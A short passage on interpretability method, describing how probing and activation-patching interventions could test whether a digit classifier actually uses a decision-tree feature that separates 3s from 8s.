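Claims about the network's internal computation need evidence from inside the network. For example, Frosst and Hinton's tree has a filter that separates 3s from 8s. To find out whether the network relies on a similar test, one could first check whether the filter's result can be predicted from the network's activations. If it can, the network contains that information but may not use it.

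The next step would be to run the network on a 3 and replace only the part of its activations that carries this information with the values from an 8. If the network uses the test, its answer should move towards 8, while an equally large change to an unrelated part should have little effect.

The test sits at a node that mostly 3s and 8s reach, so the tree also predicts that the same intervention should have little effect on the network's answers for a 1 or a 7. If those answers changed too, the network might use the feature, but not where the tree places it.

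Training on outputs alone doesn't favour trees that would pass such checks, since the targets are the same however the network computes them. The algorithm in Boix-Adserà's theorem would be a more natural candidate, because it builds its tree from conditions it can find in the network's activations. Showing that the network uses those conditions would still require the interventions.
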